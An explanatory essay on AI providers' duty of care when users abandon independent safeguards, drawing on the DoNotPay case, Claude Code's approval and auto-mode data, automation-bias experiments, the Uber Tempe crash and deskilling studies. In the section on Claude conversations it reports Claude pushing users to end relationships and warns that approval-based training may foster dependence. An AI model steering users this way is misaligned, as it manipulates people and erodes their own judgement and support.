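# Duties of care when AI systems lead people to give up their own safeguards

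## Safeguards, reliance and inducement

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming another person. Companies that provide AI systems may owe this duty to their users on several grounds, one of which concerns the safeguards that users give up. People with a capable assistant often stop checking figures, let their old software lapse, or stop calling their accountant. If the assistant then fails, or the provider changes or withdraws it, they no longer have the protection they used to have. Moral philosophy, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and software design all bear on whether the provider owes these users extra care, especially if it encouraged them to give that protection up.

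A *safeguard* is anything that would catch or limit a harm independently of the AI system. There are four kinds. An independent check compares the system's output with something else, as when a patient who has asked a chatbot about a dose also reads the leaflet in the box. A backup is a second way of doing the task, such as a paper diary that a small business keeps alongside its AI scheduling assistant. A skill is the ability to do the task unaided, or at least to notice when it has gone wrong, as when a programmer can still read and repair the code an assistant writes. The fourth kind is help from other people, such as a friend who would have advised against sending a message that a chatbot drafted.

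The word "independently" is the most important part of the definition. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is not a safeguard, because whatever caused its first mistake may well affect its second answer too. The definition also distinguishes the direct harm of a wrong answer from the harm of a missing safeguard, which occurs only when something else goes wrong. For example, an ordinary service outage can harm a firm that has let its only bookkeeper go.

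*Reliance* means acting, or skipping a precaution, because one expects the system to perform. It can be sensible, as when people accept the total on a bank statement without adding it up again. It becomes overreliance only when the system is not reliable enough to justify it. *Inducement* is conduct by a provider, or by its system, that makes a user more likely to drop a safeguard.

### Permitting, foreseeing, encouraging, compelling

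Suppose a company sells an AI tax assistant, and a customer stops using her accountant. The company permits her decision if it does nothing to stop her. It foresees the decision if it knows, or ought to know, that customers like her tend to do the same. It encourages the decision if it does anything that makes it more likely, and compels it if she has no real choice, for example because the assistant's terms forbid her to share her files with outsiders.

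Foreseeing differs from the rest because it describes what the company knows, while the others describe what it does. A company can foresee a loss that it merely permits. Much of the difficulty arises in such cases, when the company can see in its own usage data that people are dropping a protection it never told them to drop.

From weakest to strongest, the main forms of inducement are good performance alone, defaults, marketing that offers the product as a replacement, persuasion in conversation, and removal of the alternative. An inducement is stronger the more the decision is the provider's doing rather than the user's. Strength in this sense has little to do with how many people an inducement sways. For example, a default can sway millions of users even though each could easily change the setting.

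A product that performs well can lead users to give up their safeguards without any persuasion from its maker. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on research into Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The research found that new users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. On a literal reading of the definition, every product that works induces reliance in this way. A duty based on that alone would apply to the maker of any good product, which is a reason to look for a further condition.

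A default goes further, because the provider picks the setting and the user has to act to undo it. Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and every command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this "a safe default" and introduced an alternative, in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks the ones it rates as risky. In August 2026 Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

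Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users were approving 97 percent of prompts, a sign that attention falls when a system usually works. It also cites an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been laxer than a developer guarding a live database, but the 97 percent figure comes from real use. The human check had largely stopped working, then, and the classifier did better in Anthropic's own tests, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The classifier is also part of Anthropic's product, so a user who stops reviewing commands has no safeguard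 independent of the company.

### The "robot lawyer"

Marketing goes further when it names the safeguard and invites the customer to do without it. DoNotPay, which sold an online subscription for $36 every two months, did this with lawyers. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* against the company quotes its advertising at length. DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". On its website, it asked whether customers needed to hire a lawyer every time they wanted a legal document, and answered: "Luckily, no". It also discouraged customers from doing the work themselves, warning them off "iffy" letter templates and suggesting that suing for assault on their own "may not be the best approach".

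The claims had little support. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page demand letter. The FTC alleged that employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal features and that the company had hired no attorneys to test them. Subscribers complained that the service ignored important legal issues and produced documents unfit for use.

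DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 14 January 2025, requires it to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer or any other professional unless it has competent evidence.

In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that customers had wasted their money and were also "likely induced into reliance" on inadequate contracts and ineffective filings, with possibly ruinous consequences. He did not object to replacing lawyers as such, and he doubted that aggressively enforcing the lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised one that did less.

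The FTC applied the law of deceptive trade practices, which governs what a company claims. Two advocacy groups asked it to go further, one proposing disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice and the other audits of the service. The FTC (2025) declined, saying that the ban on unsubstantiated claims already dealt with the conduct it had alleged. If the robot lawyer had worked as advertised, the FTC would have had no such case, no matter how many customers had let their human lawyers go. The company might still have owed those customers a duty of care, for example when it shut down the service.

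### Conversations with Claude

Persuasion by a chatbot is a stronger inducement than an advertisement addressed to everyone, because the chatbot can respond to a person's particular doubts as they make a decision. It is also harder to observe because the conversations are private.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person comes to hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the *potential* for these outcomes.

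Software read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely, one of which is reliance and dependency. A further step grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. When the researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ones, over 95 percent were within one level, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

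Severe ratings were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments at 1 in 2,100, and for distorted action at 1 in 6,000. Severe reliance or dependency appeared in about 1 in 2,500. Moderate or severe potential reached roughly 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but stayed below 1 percent in those about software development. Evidence that a distortion had actually taken hold appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 percent for actions. Even so, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would see about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

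The conversations rated high on reliance come closest to showing a loss of safeguards. Some of these users dismissed therapy because it "never fixed it for six years", or thought that family "wouldn't be helpful". Roughly a quarter of the group had no other support, were estranged from it or explicitly rejected it. However, this does not clearly show inducement. Some users avoided other help even though Claude had recommended it, and a person whose therapy has failed for six years may have turned to Claude for that reason. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not establish whether users lost other support before or after they began relying on Claude.

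In other conversations, Claude did push users. Its replies about romantic relationships labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and included instructions such as "block them", and some users ended relationships on that basis. They may have lost a source of help or escaped a source of danger, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript alone.

Anthropic attributes much of this to users, who it says were "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude complied. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval was below average where users had acted on Claude's output and come to regret it. Sharma and colleagues warn that training a model on such ratings could create bad incentives. A provider that did so would make its system more likely to foster dependence,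 even if nobody intended that. It would then be harder to distinguish a user's free choice from the effects of the provider's design.

The figures also cover only one company's product, the classifiers make mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise. Their concept of disempowerment differs from the loss of a safeguard. A sailor who forgets celestial navigation after getting GPS has lost a backup skill but is not disempowered in their sense.

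The study is relevant to foreseeability because it shows that Anthropic has known since January 2026 at the latest that a small share of its users treat Claude as a substitute for a therapist and turn away from other help. A competitor that had not studied this could plead ignorance, but a claimant could argue that it should have done so.

### When the alternative disappears

At the top of the scale, the user no longer chooses. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) describe workers who may feel compelled to use chatbots to stay competitive or score well on performance metrics, even when they doubt that the system is reliable. They also cite LimeChat, an Indian startup that promises its business clients "you never have to hire again" and aims to replace over 80 percent of customer service agents. The client makes that choice for its customers, who used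 to be able to reach a person. Ghosh and colleagues argue against the dominance of chatbots in general and do not say how common such compulsion is. In both examples, an employer or another business stands between the AI provider and the person who loses the safeguard, which complicates the question of who, if anyone, owes that person a duty of care.

### Negligence and the duty to strangers

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over three rounds. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. The experts judged users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and assigned the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These are opinions about who ought to act, but an injured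 user who wants compensation needs a legal claim, usually in negligence.

In English and American law, a claimant in negligence must prove four things: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care; the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have; the breach caused harm; and the harm is of a kind the law compensates. A careless company is therefore not liable in negligence if it owed the claimant no duty. Duty is rarely in doubt where someone's own actions cause physical injury. Drivers, for example, owe a duty to other people on the road. The law gives narrower protection against purely financial loss. There is also generally no duty to protect a stranger from a danger one did not create. An adult who walks past a stranger's child drowning in a shallow pond commits no tort, even if the rescue would have been easy. Exceptions include certain relationships,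 such as that of parent and child.

A provider can invoke that rule. It never undertook to make sure users kept their accountants, therapists or arithmetic skills, and users make their own decisions. For example, one woman chose to dismiss her lawyer after consulting ChatGPT. The obvious reply is that a company that encouraged users to give up a safeguard was involved in its loss.

This leaves two questions. The first is whether inducement creates a duty where there would otherwise be none and, if so, how strong the inducement must be. The second is what the duty requires of the provider: a warning, a more reliable system, notice before a change, or help restoring the old protection. Neither answer determines the other. A court could find a duty readily and hold that a clear warning discharges it, or find one only in extreme cases and then require a great deal of the provider.

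## Why people stop checking a system that usually works

A provider facing a claim over a lost safeguard would find it hard to argue that it could not have known its users would stop checking. Psychologists have studied this habit since the early 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and more recently among doctors and programmers who use language models.

*Complacency* is monitoring an automated system less because it usually works. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated cue over other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous drug combination because the software gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign. The driver may not have looked for a sign, may have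 seen it but trusted the satnav more, or may have looked at it without taking it in.

Errors of omission are harder to prevent because when an alert is missing, nothing on the screen gives the user a reason to check. A wrong prompt is visible, so a wary user can question it and a designer can attach a warning to it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. People with several things to do look where they expect trouble. Each uneventful hour lowers that expectation, so they look less often and are less likely to be looking when a failure comes. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 30 seconds. Someone who glances at the gauge every 20 seconds will always have a chance to see it, but someone who glances every two minutes will miss it about three times in four. So although a more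 reliable system fails less often, its users tend to catch a smaller share of its failures.

### The cockpit experiments

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Volunteers did a simplified flying task on a computer, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, and the volunteer was supposed to notice and step in. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and rose and fell for others.

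Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four fifths among those whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When volunteers only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently under both conditions, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. Volunteers with other tasks seem to have shifted their attention to the ones that visibly needed it. However, the experiment compared constant with varying reliability, so it shows the effect of predictable performance rather than of a low failure rate.

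In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick added a comparison with people who had no automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the experiment to the industry. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid that told them when something needed attention and half with the instruments alone. The aid sometimes failed to give a prompt or gave a wrong one, but the instruments were always accurate.

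When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. However, *Automation*, which describes a similar comparison, reports that people with an aid did modestly better on the events where it made no error.

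### Expertise, training and warnings

Students in a simulator have less reason to take care than a pilot with passengers. But Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from their review that experts are also prone to complacency, that simple practice does not cure it, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

The evidence on training is slightly better. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people specifically about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. That would make sense if training teaches people to distrust a prompt but not when to look for a missing one. The same study found that two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone.

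Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That finding came from a post hoc analysis, and it may only mean that pilots who are generally conscientious are also more careful with automation.

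Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested a newer kind of training by recruiting doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, enrolment was 44 and the course had to include hands-on practice in evaluating a model's output. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with errors that the researchers had planted in three cases.

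Doctors who saw the planted errors scored about 73 percent on diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for those who did not. Their training did not prevent this gap. Because the trial had no group without AI, it measures how much bad advice lowered accuracy, but not the overall effect of having an assistant.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several other trials that bear on the overall effect. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' accuracy fell, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

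The measured rate of automation bias depends on which assessments are counted. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, and the researchers recorded whether each estimate was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their estimate to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The study reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. The rate would be higher if it excluded the assessments in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not change the reported rate, although it made the resulting errors larger.

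### Programmers and their agents

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, but data from coding agents cover months of use. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of sessions in which users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions rises from about 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent by their 750th session.

Growing trust is one explanation, and the gradual rise fits it. But Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped using it early.

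Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean these users have replaced one safeguard with another, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. When Claude classified the reasons for a large sample of them, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Users who interrupted because Claude was slow may not have been reading what it did.

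People can become less careful about approving commands within a single session. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17 percent of them early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules effectively allowed any command.

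Yet users still check some of what Claude proposes. They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a single command. Plans come up less often, take more thought to evaluate and are easy to change before the work begins. Users seem to focus their attention where they think it will be useful.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

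The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching several times. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because of concerns about false alarms, and to leave the response to the operator. The system did not alert the operator during that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the collision, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

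The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time to prevent the crash.

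She had already completed the route 73 times with the automated system driving. Uber's training programme lasted three weeks and included exercises with motorised pedestrian dummies. The company banned phones and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. The NTSB considered the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency, and cited research showing that people detect fewer failures in systems that seldom fail. The label is debatable, since streaming a show at the wheel is a deliberate breach of the rules and nobody can know whether she would have done it in a less capable car. But Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking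 its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it checked the video from its in-car cameras infrequently, so it knew that its operators' attention was unreliable.

Uber had meanwhile removed two safeguards that did not depend on that attention. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, saying that a new tablet had made logging simpler. This allowed Uber to run more cars, but the NTSB concluded that it also removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

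A second person may not have helped much, since pairs in the crew experiments missed as much as people working alone. However, a colleague in the next seat could have made it awkward to watch television, an effect those experiments did not test. The NTSB made a similar point when it described the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's set-up switched these off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. But a track test by Thatcham Research,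 a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

After the crash, Uber left the factory braking on, having overcome the technical obstacle by moving its radars to a different frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority. It also put a second person back in the car. None of this settles who was legally liable, because the NTSB does not assign fault and federal law bars its accident reports from evidence in damages suits.

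### When checking less is sensible

Even an ideal monitor will sometimes miss a failure, because nobody can look at everything at once. A missed failure therefore does not prove that a person was checking too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to research on complacency in 2000. They argued that researchers can call people complacent only after working out how often they should have looked and showing that they looked less.

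A rough version of that calculation is simple. Let *p* be the chance that a given output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of checking. For someone who cares only about the average result, a check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that one output in 1,000 is wrong and that a check catches 80 percent of errors. If an error costs $500, each check saves an average of 40 cents, so a person should skip it if the time it takes is worth more than that. If an error costs $50,000, each check saves an average of $40. A user who skims routine emails and reads contracts closely is therefore acting sensibly, and the programmers who approve commands with little scrutiny but challenge plans may be doing something similar.

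Most studies do not show whether people are justified in checking less. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which knowledge workers did less analysis of their own when they used generative AI, particularly if they had confidence in it. A survey of this kind does not establish whether the confidence was deserved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people that comes closer. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, which could be a sensible way to save effort. They were also less likely to correct it if they viewed AI favourably. That is harder to defend, unless their view came from experience of how accurate the suggestions were.

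*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate good reliance from bad. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

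Chanda and colleagues then looked only at the cases where reliance could make a difference. Physicians adopted the AI's answer 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who trusted the AI blindly would score 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second, so these physicians were exercising judgment, though imperfectly.

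The physicians' judgment failed mainly when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. Those who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they found no citation supporting the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they found one. These numbers are small, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so the questions with misleading ones may have been harder in other ways. Trusting a supported answer was still a good rule, though a careful person following it could abandon a correct answer. The AI was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of the physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise.

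The calculation also leaves out who bears the loss. An operator who stops watching the road saves herself some tedium, but much of the risk falls on pedestrians, who have no say. And it assumes that users know *p*, which they usually have to guess from their own experience with the system, whereas the provider can measure it across millions of uses. Users who have stopped checking cannot update their guess, so if a new version makes more errors, they may find out later than everyone else.

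## Skills that fade when the system does the work

A person who has stopped checking an AI system can start again, provided they still know how. *Deskilling* means losing the ability to do a task unaided, or never acquiring it, because a system does the task. It removes a safeguard that complacency only leaves unused. For example, a bookkeeper who has let software reconcile the accounts for ten years may decide, after a scare, to go through this month's figures by hand and find that she no longer recognises a wrong one.

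Deskilling lowers *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, and so makes checking less worthwhile. In the earlier example of a $50,000 error, each check saved $40 on average when the bookkeeper caught 80 percent of errors. If her skill fades until she would catch only 20 percent, each check saves $10 on average. A check that takes $20 worth of her time is then no longer worth making, so telling her to be more careful would do little good.

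People can perform poorly without AI for three reasons. They may have lost a skill, like the bookkeeper, or never learned it, like a trainee who has only ever used the software. Or they may still have the skill but try less hard. Effort might return within a day, but a lost skill probably takes practice to recover, and the trainee needs teaching. Most studies measure only a score, so working out which of these the researchers observed takes some care.

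### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system, which marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

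The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

This was an observational study that didn't assign doctors to work with AI at random, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. The workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet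 Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. She also notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, when they do most of their looking. That figure would have helped separate lost skill from lower effort, since a doctor who hurries will miss growths they could still recognise.

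The decline was uneven. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Some of the fall at those centres may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. Looking only at the later months, this seems to be an improvement of about three percentage points, but it was no better than the unassisted rate before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because doctors in the unassisted groups may already have become used to it. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether those doctors in each trial had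 used AI before.

### A null result in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In the Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

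| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting point.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the deskilling effect may disappear once doctors no longer use AI. This is a hopeful reading, but the trial did not measure a recovery. It did not test the doctors' unassisted performance during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether their skills had declined.

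Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing measurable from the AI and may never have relied on it. The less experienced ones were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small growths, which would fit their steady detection rate for advanced adenomas, the Norwegian measure might not have picked up a similar decline.

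A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unassisted detection kept improving. A letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), accepts that deskilling may be less of a problem in that setting but raises a different one. Doctors working without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those working with it, and also found more large adenomas. The letter attributes this to AI drawing doctors' attention towards trivial growths. If so, this is a failure of attention that switching the system off would fix.

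Together, these studies make it difficult for a company selling medical AI to claim it could not have foreseen that experienced doctors might lose skills by using it, though the studies do not establish that this happens.

Three months may also be too short to detect a loss of skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes 2018 research by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

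### When the assistant disappears

Effort can drop much sooner. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that people had given up.

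In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final problems and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. But the comparison was skewed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI.

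The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on simple fractions before introducing the AI. The AI group solved 71 percent of the problems and the control group 77 percent, which narrowed the gap from 17 percentage points to 6. The AI group skipped 10 percent and the control group 7 percent, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The gaps were wider again in a third experiment, which used reading comprehension. The AI group solved 76 percent of the final problems and skipped 8 percent, while the control group solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent. The finding on performance was therefore consistent across all three experiments. The evidence on persistence is weaker because it rests mainly on the flawed first experiment and on 168 people in the third.

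Participants probably didn't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had more practice, which may account for part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also propose that people who get answers in seconds come to expect that speed, so working alone starts to feel harder than it did. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed to lose a helpful tool. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist, whereas an accountant preparing a client's tax return would have more.

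How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with AI said they had mostly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. However, participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89 percent, well above the control group, so the groups probably differed in ways that three easy questions at the start did not reveal.

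Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. If it fades overnight, it matters mostly during an outage, when people have to take over at once.

### People who are still learning

The evidence is stronger for people who have not yet acquired a skill. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The final version was published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with GPT Base, or with GPT Tutor. GPT Base was a plain chat interface to GPT-4.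 GPT Tutor used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer, and teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those with books, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the group with books. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the group with books, so the tutor's design prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores did not lead to higher exam scores.

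GPT-4 answered only about half of the practice problems correctly, so it might have taught students its own mistakes. But Bastani and colleagues think over-dependence was the main cause. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and students who get the answer that way don't practice solving the problem.

Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or realize they had done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better when they had not. This seriously weakens any argument that users can look after their own skills, because they see themselves succeeding with the assistant and get no sign of what they could do alone until they have to work without it.

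*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, found a similar loss among working programmers. Fifty-two developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the rest averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

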